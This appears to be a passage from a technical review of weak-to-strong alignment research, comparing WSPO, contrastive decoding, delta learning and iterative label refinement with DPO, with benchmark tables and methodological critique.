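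Longer responses probably account for some of WSPO's gain. With the Qwen models, WSPO led DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 12.7 and 14.9 points in length-controlled win rate, and by 5 to 6 points more in raw win rate. The Arena-Hard results are not corrected for length.

The quality of the baselines is harder to judge. Zhu and colleagues tried six values of β for DPO on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and none beat the untuned model on Arena-Hard. A SimPO baseline for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0 and 3.5 percent under two settings, compared with 50.3 percent for the untuned model and 52.6 for WSPO. Scores this low suggest a failed training run, so they are weak evidence about SimPO. Results on Anthropic's dialogues were closer. With GPT-4o mini as judge, WSPO won 61.8 percent of comparisons with the human-preferred responses and DPO won 57.8, each with a reported uncertainty of over 2 points.

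### Why a small change in the weak model helps so much

DPO hardly improved the weak models themselves. It raised Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's Arena-Hard score from 2.4 to 4.0 percent and lowered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's from 12.6 to 11.2, yet the Llama student gained almost 9 points. Training with a 0.5B Qwen model that had not benefited from DPO still raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score to 45.0. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small models learn useful changes but lack the ability to benefit from them. The student could also have learned a style that the judge scored highly.

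They don't explain why the student amplifies the change, but the choice of γ must be part of the answer. In one control, they replaced the weak model with the 7B model's own versions before and after DPO. With Qwen2.5-72B as judge, the Arena-Hard scores in percent were:

| Training of Qwen2-7B-Base | Arena-Hard |
|--|--|
| SFT | 4.7 |
| DPO | 11.2 |
| WSPO from its own change, γ = 1 | 10.9 |
| WSPO from its own change, γ = 0.1 | 15.3 |
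| WSPO from the 1.5B model's change, γ = 0.1 | 27.7 |

Copying the larger model's own change reproduced DPO, as expected. Amplifying that change added about 4 points, and using the smaller model's change added another 12. I find it surprising that a weaker source worked so much better. Perhaps DPO changed the small model more, in which case the same γ would have meant a larger target shift. Comparing the average size of the two log ratios would show whether this happened.

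The difference between the two weak models seems to matter more than the text used for training. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback's rejected responses, its Arena-Hard score still rose from 34.4 to 40.3 percent under the same judge, compared with 45.2 percent when they trained it on the chosen responses.

Not every change transfers well, though. Training the 7B base model on the difference between Qwen2-1.5B before and after all of its instruction training raised the 7B model's score only from 7.7 to 9.3 percent. Much of that difference may consist of knowledge and skills that the strong model has to learn from good examples.

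### Writing training examples by contrast

ConG uses the two versions of the weak model to write text through contrastive decoding, an existing way of choosing each token by comparing two models. SePO used a similar per-token ratio to select parts of existing responses. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, the score for a candidate token is

$$g(y_t) = (1-\alpha)\, w(y_t) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

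Here *w*(*y_t*) is the weak model's log ratio for that token alone. With α = 1, this is ordinary decoding from the aligned model. Lower values favour tokens that alignment made more likely. The experiments used 0.5 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama. At α = 0.5, three candidates might score as follows:

| Token | Probability after alignment | Probability before alignment | Score |
|--|--|--|--|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.44 |
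| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00 |

The aligned model would normally write A, but contrastive decoding selects B. Token C has the highest score only because its probability rose from extremely low to very low. To avoid selecting such tokens, the method excludes any token that is less than a tenth as likely as the aligned model's top token.

SFT first trains the student on these responses. The student then writes its own response to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the weak models' contrastive response to its own. This second stage assumes that the contrastive response is better. The paper argues that this response should have a higher implicit reward, because the student can only imitate it imperfectly. But that reward comes from the weak models, and it may not score a strong student's response higher even when that response is better.

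The weak models had 3 billion parameters. This table averages raw and controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where the controls correct for length and style respectively:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|--|--|--|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| SFT on the aligned weak model's ordinary responses | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Tao and Li's method | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| WSPO, altered | 25.6 | 18.1 |
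| ConG, SFT stage only | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| ConG, both stages | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the two forms of SFT, which used the same prompts and took about the same time to train. Contrastive decoding improved the Qwen student by 12.1 points and the Llama student by 9.5. The contrastive responses also came from greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, so a fair baseline would use both. The published training times exclude the time spent generating the responses, which requires running two weak models at every token.

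The comparison with WSPO is much less fair. The researchers replaced WSPO's training responses with ones from the weak model, and they acknowledge that this lowers its performance. Both students performed well below their starting level after training with the altered version.

Response length also matters here. The Qwen student's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 21.7 points, but its length-controlled rate rose by only 10.7. For the Llama student, the increases were 13.1 and 10.2 points. In one printed example, the untrained Llama model answers the question "Who wears short shorts?" with a joke, and the trained one with a long list. GPT-5 and a small group of human raters ranked the methods in the same order, although they could share the original judge's bias toward detail.

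A more serious problem is that the preferences came from an explicit reward model, although the paper presents weak-to-strong training as a way to avoid both human feedback and such models. The preference data for aligning the weak models consisted of the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, chosen by an 8B reward model. This reward model was larger than the 3B weak models and about as large as the students.

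The results table for the strong models omits an obvious baseline, which is DPO on the strong model's own responses, ranked by the same reward model. This kind of DPO raised the 3B Qwen model's average by about 15 points, and ConG raised the 7B student's by 17.5, so training the 7B model directly with DPO might have done about as well.

### Which errors cancel

In delta learning, a fault cancels out only if the two small models have it equally. If the larger one has more of it, the student learns the fault as an improvement. Geng and colleagues found a possible example in Do-Anything-Now, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training). Qwen2.5-3B scored 49.0 percent and the 1.5B model scored 77.7, so the training preferred responses from the less resistant model. The student's score fell from 87.7 to 62.3.

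This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.2-3B was more resistant than its 1B partner (95.0 against 87.0 percent), yet the student trained on their responses still fell to 73.0 percent. Training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered the score to 68.7 percent. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts used in all these runs provided little safety training.

WSPO and ConG compare a model with an earlier version of itself, so faults from pretraining should cancel more completely. Anything that alignment added remains, including biases from the preference labels, such as favoring longer answers. WSPO with γ = 0.1 multiplies these biases by ten along with the useful changes. ConG searches for tokens with a high ratio, so it will tend to find those whose ratio overstates the improvement. It also trains the student to imitate the weak model's text, including any factual errors. WSPO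 is less likely to pass on these errors because it uses each text only to compare the models.

In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, the teacher's model family made little difference. The Qwen student averaged 52.7 with a Qwen teacher and 51.7 with a Llama teacher, while the Llama student averaged 41.6 with a Llama teacher and 42.8 with a Qwen teacher. The theory suggests that a teacher from another family could be safer, because it may share fewer of the student's errors. Either family-specific errors mattered little here, or the two families make similar mistakes.

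An aligned weak model is easy to download, so these methods are practical for anyone training an open model. But using one as a stand-in for human supervision assumes that the hardest work is already done. Delta learning is easier to adapt to human supervision because it needs only two responses of different quality. Geng and colleagues suggest asking people to make small edits to a model's responses or to deliberately damage good ones. People might do either reliably even if they couldn't write a response as good as the student's.

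It is uncertain how far a student could surpass its teachers this way. In the Tülu experiment, the largest gap was 11.4 points, between the student and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and that pair of teachers produced the smallest gain of the three. ConG also helped a 7B student less with a 1.5B teacher than with a 7B one.

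## Preference optimization compared with repairing the demonstrations

Most of the methods so far use a weak model's comparisons to adjust the student directly, but the comparisons can also be used to improve the texts the student learns from. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested both uses on students that had learned from a weak model's faulty answers. DPO gave these students little or no improvement over SFT. Replacing some of the faulty answers and retraining, which they call iterative label refinement (ILR), did better in all four settings.

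This is good evidence that repeated DPO with a weak judge can fail when the student starts from a flawed SFT model. It is weaker evidence that repairing the texts is generally a better use of weak comparisons, because no experiment used weak comparisons to train a student with a good starting point.

### A weak writer and a weak judge

Ye and colleagues followed Burns and colleagues' design but had the weak model write full answers. They trained this small model on the correct answers to half of each dataset, then had it answer the other half. Its answers became the student's demonstrations, the example texts the student imitates during SFT.

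Another copy of the small model served as the judge. The researchers saved the first copy at ten points during its training and paired the answers from these versions with the correct ones. The judge learned to pick the correct answer from each pair. Every rejected answer came from a small, partly trained model, so the judge may have learned to recognize that model's writing as well as its mistakes.

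| Task | Weak model | Student | Approximate range of student scores (%) |
|--|--|--|--|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | 35–39 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | 66–72 |
| BIRD (database queries) | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B | 36–44 |
| SaferPaca (instructions, some unsafe) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | 59–67 |

The last column shows the results of both methods over about six rounds, as plotted in their charts. The score is the share of correct final answers on GSM8K and the share of queries that return the right result on BIRD. On SaferPaca, the only open-ended task, it is the win rate against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4o.

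After SFT on the weak demonstrations, the students beat the weak models on every task but did much worse than the same models trained on correct answers. In the first setting, only about a third of the weak demonstrations were correct. Training the student on the answers used to train the weak model could have brought it roughly to its ceiling, as in Cui and colleagues' experiment, so neither ILR nor DPO reduces the number of labels needed here.

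### How ILR replaces demonstrations

Each round of ILR has five steps:

1. Split the current demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the student's pretrained model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it did not train on.
4. Ask the weak judge to compare each new answer with the current demonstration.
5. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to 15 percent of the dataset, starting with those where the judge was most confident.

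SFT then trains a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the whole revised set, and the next round revises that set again. The split matters because a model tends to repeat the demonstrations it trained on, including their mistakes. Because each student starts from the pretrained model, it can inherit an earlier student's errors only through the revised texts.

In the first GSM8K setting, the student had about 4,250 questions, so each round could replace about 640 demonstrations. Over several rounds, the share of correct demonstrations rose from about 34 percent to about 40 percent.

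Ye and colleagues argue that the demonstrations will improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. This holds only if the new answers are at least as good as the current ones. Let *A* be the number of questions where only the new answer is right, *B* the number where only the current demonstration is right, and *a* the judge's accuracy on these questions. If ILR accepts every answer the judge prefers, the number of correct demonstrations changes by

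$$aA - (1-a)B$$

which is positive when *a* > *B*/(*A* + *B*). With *A* = 150, *B* = 100 and *a* = 0.6, ILR corrects 90 demonstrations and spoils 40. If later rounds reverse the numbers, so that *A* = 100 and *B* = 150, the same judge corrects 60 and spoils 60, and progress stops.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) show that, under common probabilistic assumptions, both label refinement and plain training on weak labels leave an irreducible error. An ideal but impractical procedure could avoid this error.

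As a control, Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of demonstrations in each round without using the judge. Performance fell on all tasks, so the judge's choices mattered. The fall is a little surprising because the students were more accurate than the weak model, so one might expect their answers to help. Training on only half of the data may have made the new answers worse. Ye and colleagues suggest the cause was model collapse, the decline that can follow when models train on unselected model output.

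### The regularization dilemma

In DPO, β controls how strongly training keeps the student close to its reference model, here the flawed SFT model. Ye and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 10 in the first GSM8K setting and ran four rounds of DPO with each value. They did this separately with the weak judge, with an oracle that checked answers against the correct ones, and with an even mix of the two.

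Smaller values of β consistently worked better with the oracle. With the weak judge, small values left the student worse than the SFT model, and only a narrow range of larger values gave any improvement. The paper attributes this to overoptimization, in which the student keeps improving by the judge's standard while its answers get worse.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the SFT model gives the right answer 36 percent of the time and an ordinary wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The other 4 percent are wrong answers that a flawed judge overrates, perhaps because of their layout. The flawed judge gives the three kinds rewards of 1, 0 and 2, while a reliable judge gives 1, 0 and 0. The best policy multiplies each probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to one:

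| β | Right answers, reliable judge | Right answers, flawed judge | Overrated answers, flawed judge |
|--|--|--|--|
| 10 | 38% | 38% | 5% |
| 3 | 44% | 43% | 7% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 24% | 75% |

Weaker regularization always helps with the reliable judge, but with the flawed judge it helps only until overrated answers dominate the student's output. At β = 10, the student avoids this problem but hardly changes.

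A student that has learned many errors during SFT needs to change a lot, but large changes under DPO are risky when the judge is weak. The measurements fit this account. With the oracle, the runs that moved further from the SFT model gained more accuracy. ILR moved the student further in one round than DPO did, and still improved it with the weak judge. Cui and colleagues' slot-filling experiment also fits, since they set β to 2 and gained only 0.3 points.

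*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that β also multiplies the gradient, so changing it alters the speed of learning, which makes sweeps over β harder to interpret. In its experiments, a very small β kept the policy close to the reference model, although a small β is usually expected to let the policy move further away. This is probably a minor problem for Ye and colleagues, because their optimizer, RMSprop, mostly cancels a constant factor in the gradient, as AdamW does.

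The other paper, *GAW-PO* (2026), found that ordinary DPO did best near β = 0.02 and got much worse at lower values. A version of the loss that weights tokens differently kept improving as β fell to 0.002, where it beat every ordinary DPO run in the sweep. The narrow range of useful values therefore depends partly on the loss. It is not known whether the weighted version would also work well with a weak judge.

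The learning rate may also matter. For the 7B student, Ye and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for SFT, including the retraining in ILR, and 0.000001 for DPO. DPO usually needs a lower rate, but a hundredfold difference could partly explain why the students changed by different amounts. Even with the oracle, four rounds of DPO improved accuracy by only about a tenth of its starting value, or roughly 4 points, so errors in the comparisons can't be the only thing that limited DPO.

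### Scores over four rounds

Exact scores are available for the first GSM8K setting, where Ye and colleagues also tried several variants of DPO. Two of these borrow parts of ILR. In sDPO, two students trained on separate halves of the data write the responses. In wsDPO, the judge compares a student's response with the original weak demonstration. The others change the loss. The table gives accuracy in percent:

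| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| sDPO | 36.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 33.4 |
| wsDPO | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| IPO | 36.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| cDPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| rDPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| ILR | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Judging by the charts, the SFT model scored between 35 and 36.5 percent, so ILR's best score was about 2 to 3.5 points higher.

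After one round, ILR led DPO by only 0.6 points. By the fourth it led by 3.8, partly because DPO had lost 1.8 points since its first round. A researcher with a validation set would have stopped DPO early. When each method is judged by its best round, ILR led wsDPO, the strongest variant, by 2.3 points. The paper gives the size of the GSM8K test set as 3,000 problems, which would make the standard error of a difference about 1.2 points. The fourth-round gap is therefore clear, but the gap between the best rounds is just under two standard errors. The table gives no error margins for variation between training runs.

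The conservative and robust losses (cDPO and rDPO) did not solve DPO's problems. cDPO lost only 0.6 points over the four rounds, which is consistent with its built-in stopping point, but it never improved on its first round. rDPO ended slightly below ordinary DPO. Ye and colleagues suspect that the judge's errors were too systematic for methods designed to handle random label flips. They do not report the error rates they assumed for either loss or whether they tuned them.

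### Tuning, comparisons and compute

Ye and colleagues tuned DPO a fair amount. Besides sweeping β, they trained on only the most confident 15 percent of the weak comparisons, because this gave 36 percent accuracy after one round, compared with 32 percent when they used all of them. This 4-point difference is larger than any gap between ILR and DPO in the table, which suggests that selecting the comparisons matters at least as much as the choice of loss.

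The paper does not report varying DPO's learning rate or number of epochs, nor does it state which β was used in the main comparison. DPO's later scores in the table are also lower than any value marked on the axis of the main chart for the same setting. The table and chart probably come from different runs, perhaps with different values of β. ILR was also tuned, with replacement limits of 5, 15, 20 and 30 percent.

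DPO required more comparisons from the judge than ILR did. For DPO, the student wrote six answers to each question, which made three pairs to compare. In the first setting, this came to about 12,750 comparisons per round, while ILR needed at most 4,250. After filtering, DPO trained on about 1,900 pairs, and ILR changed at most 640 demonstrations.

Repairing the demonstrations needed more training than DPO. Each round trains two models on half of the data and one on all of it, which is equivalent to two full SFT runs. DPO used more computation to generate responses. Ye and colleagues did not equalize computation between the methods, but compute alone seems unlikely to explain the result, since the control without a judge was retrained just as often and got worse.

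A more important difference is how the pairs are selected. On GSM8K, ILR consulted the judge only when the new answer and the demonstration ended in different numbers. The paper describes no such rule for DPO. If a student is right 36 percent of the time and its answers are independent, both answers are wrong in 41 percent of pairs and both are right in 13 percent, which leaves 46 percent with one right and one wrong answer. The actual share would be lower because a student tends to repeat its mistakes. When both answers are right or both are wrong, DPO can learn only about presentation or partial steps.

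In ILR's first round, the judge also compares a student's answer with one by the small model, which resembles the pairs it was trained on, whereas in DPO it compares two answers by a larger model. The wsDPO variant removes this difference and beat DPO by 0.4 points in the first round and 1.0 in the second, but its performance still declined. The type of pair therefore seems to explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Reporting the judge's accuracy on both kinds of pair would have helped settle this.

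### People working against the clock

Ye and colleagues then replaced the small models with paid workers. They gave the workers one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 responses to everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. Llama 3 70B was the student, and GPT-4o judged its responses on AlpacaEval.

Here both methods received the same number of comparisons, 1,000 per round for two rounds. ILR improved the student steadily and ended ahead of DPO at all four values of β from 0.01 to 1. But DPO did not fail as it had with the small models. It improved quickly and then levelled off with weak regularization, and improved slowly with strong regularization. According to the paper, the pattern most resembled that of the earlier runs with bad demonstrations and reliable comparisons. People can evidently compare two everyday answers fairly well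 in under a minute, even if they can't write a good one in two minutes.

One instruction was to explain the concept of a random forest, a machine-learning method. A worker described it as a natural forest missing from maps, and another later replaced this with the student's correct explanation. On more than 20 percent of questions in each of the two rounds, workers were at least moderately confident that the student's answer was better. They chose it less often in the second round, so further rounds may have brought little improvement.

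The tuning was again reasonable. Ye and colleagues tried five confidence cut-offs for DPO's comparisons and three replacement limits for ILR, and kept the ones that worked best in the first round. They mention no separate validation set, so they may have chosen these settings on the test prompts, which would have helped both methods. The runs with other values of β may have been at a disadvantage because they reused comparisons of responses from the β = 0.1 model.

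Length is a bigger concern, because the workers' responses were generally shorter than GPT-4's answers to the same kind of instruction, and GPT-4o may prefer longer ones. If workers tended to accept the student's answer when it was more detailed, ILR would have lengthened the training texts and raised the win rate for that reason alone. The paper reports no length-controlled results.

### A student with a better start

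A defender of preference optimization could reply that these students started in an unusually bad state. In the first GSM8K setting, about two thirds of the texts the student had imitated were wrong. Most developers start DPO from a model trained on good demonstrations, which has less to unlearn and could therefore tolerate the strong regularization that a weak judge requires.

Ye and colleagues tested only part of this. DPO with oracle comparisons improved both the flawed SFT model and one trained on only the correct demonstrations. DPO with weak comparisons failed when it started from the flawed model. They did not try weak comparisons with the better SFT model, which is the case the reply depends on. They also note that their results may not extend to reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

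*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) provides evidence for this missing case. The method trains a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, on 500 labelled pairs and uses it to label a much larger set. On HH-RLHF, students trained on the probe's labels outperformed both their SFT models and students trained on random labels, a control missing from most work on weak supervision. The probe's labels were less useful with DPO than with the other losses tested, and smoothing the labels helped. Weak comparisons can therefore improve a model after SFT, although DPO appears to overfit their errors, as Ye and colleagues found.

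The gains in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, which started from instruction-tuned students, also support the reply. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, supports it too. Its Llama 3.2 3B models learned substantially from weak supervision only after SFT on written-out reasoning. Models also given further pretraining on relevant text did best in all three weak-supervision settings.

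When comparisons are reliable, preference training often seems worth its cost. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) used GPT-4o as the annotator and varied the split of a fixed budget between demonstrations and preferences. Under most cost assumptions, spending more on preferences after some initial SFT worked better. On mathematics, spending less than a tenth of the budget on SFT was enough to make later preference training much more effective.

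*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) is closer to a direct comparison of the two uses, since it compares DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers with SFT on correct answers alone. DPO scored 4.8 percent higher when the model had one attempt at each question but 11 percent lower when it had eight. It improved the first answer but reduced the variety of answers. The pairs were labelled by correctness, so the result is only limited evidence about training with a weak judge.

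The choice between the two uses may also matter less than the source of the good text. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that DPO's results depended most on the quality of the chosen responses. When the chosen responses were fixed and the student wrote the rejected ones, DPO performed much like SFT on the chosen responses. In the first GSM8K setting, DPO's chosen responses came from a student that was wrong on most problems, so this finding would predict a small gain there even with a better judge. The finding is harder to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' results, in which training on the difference between two weak responses helped but imitating the better one did not.

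Ye and colleagues suggest combining the methods, with DPO after several rounds of ILR. No published study seems to have tested this, or to have repeated the comparison between ILR and DPO with the same weak judge. The nearest experiment is in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026). Between the first SFT stage and DPO, it added a stage of SFT on selected answers that the model had written itself. The scores in percent were:

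| Model | First SFT stage | DPO directly | Second SFT stage, then DPO |
|--|--|--|--|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.0 | 78.8 | 79.6 |

Improving the SFT model first nearly doubled the total gain for the smaller model, which started from a low score. The larger model started at 79 percent and gained almost nothing either way. The extra stage also added training, and the experiment did not vary label reliability. Still, the results suggest that DPO and better training texts can complement each other when the student starts out weak.
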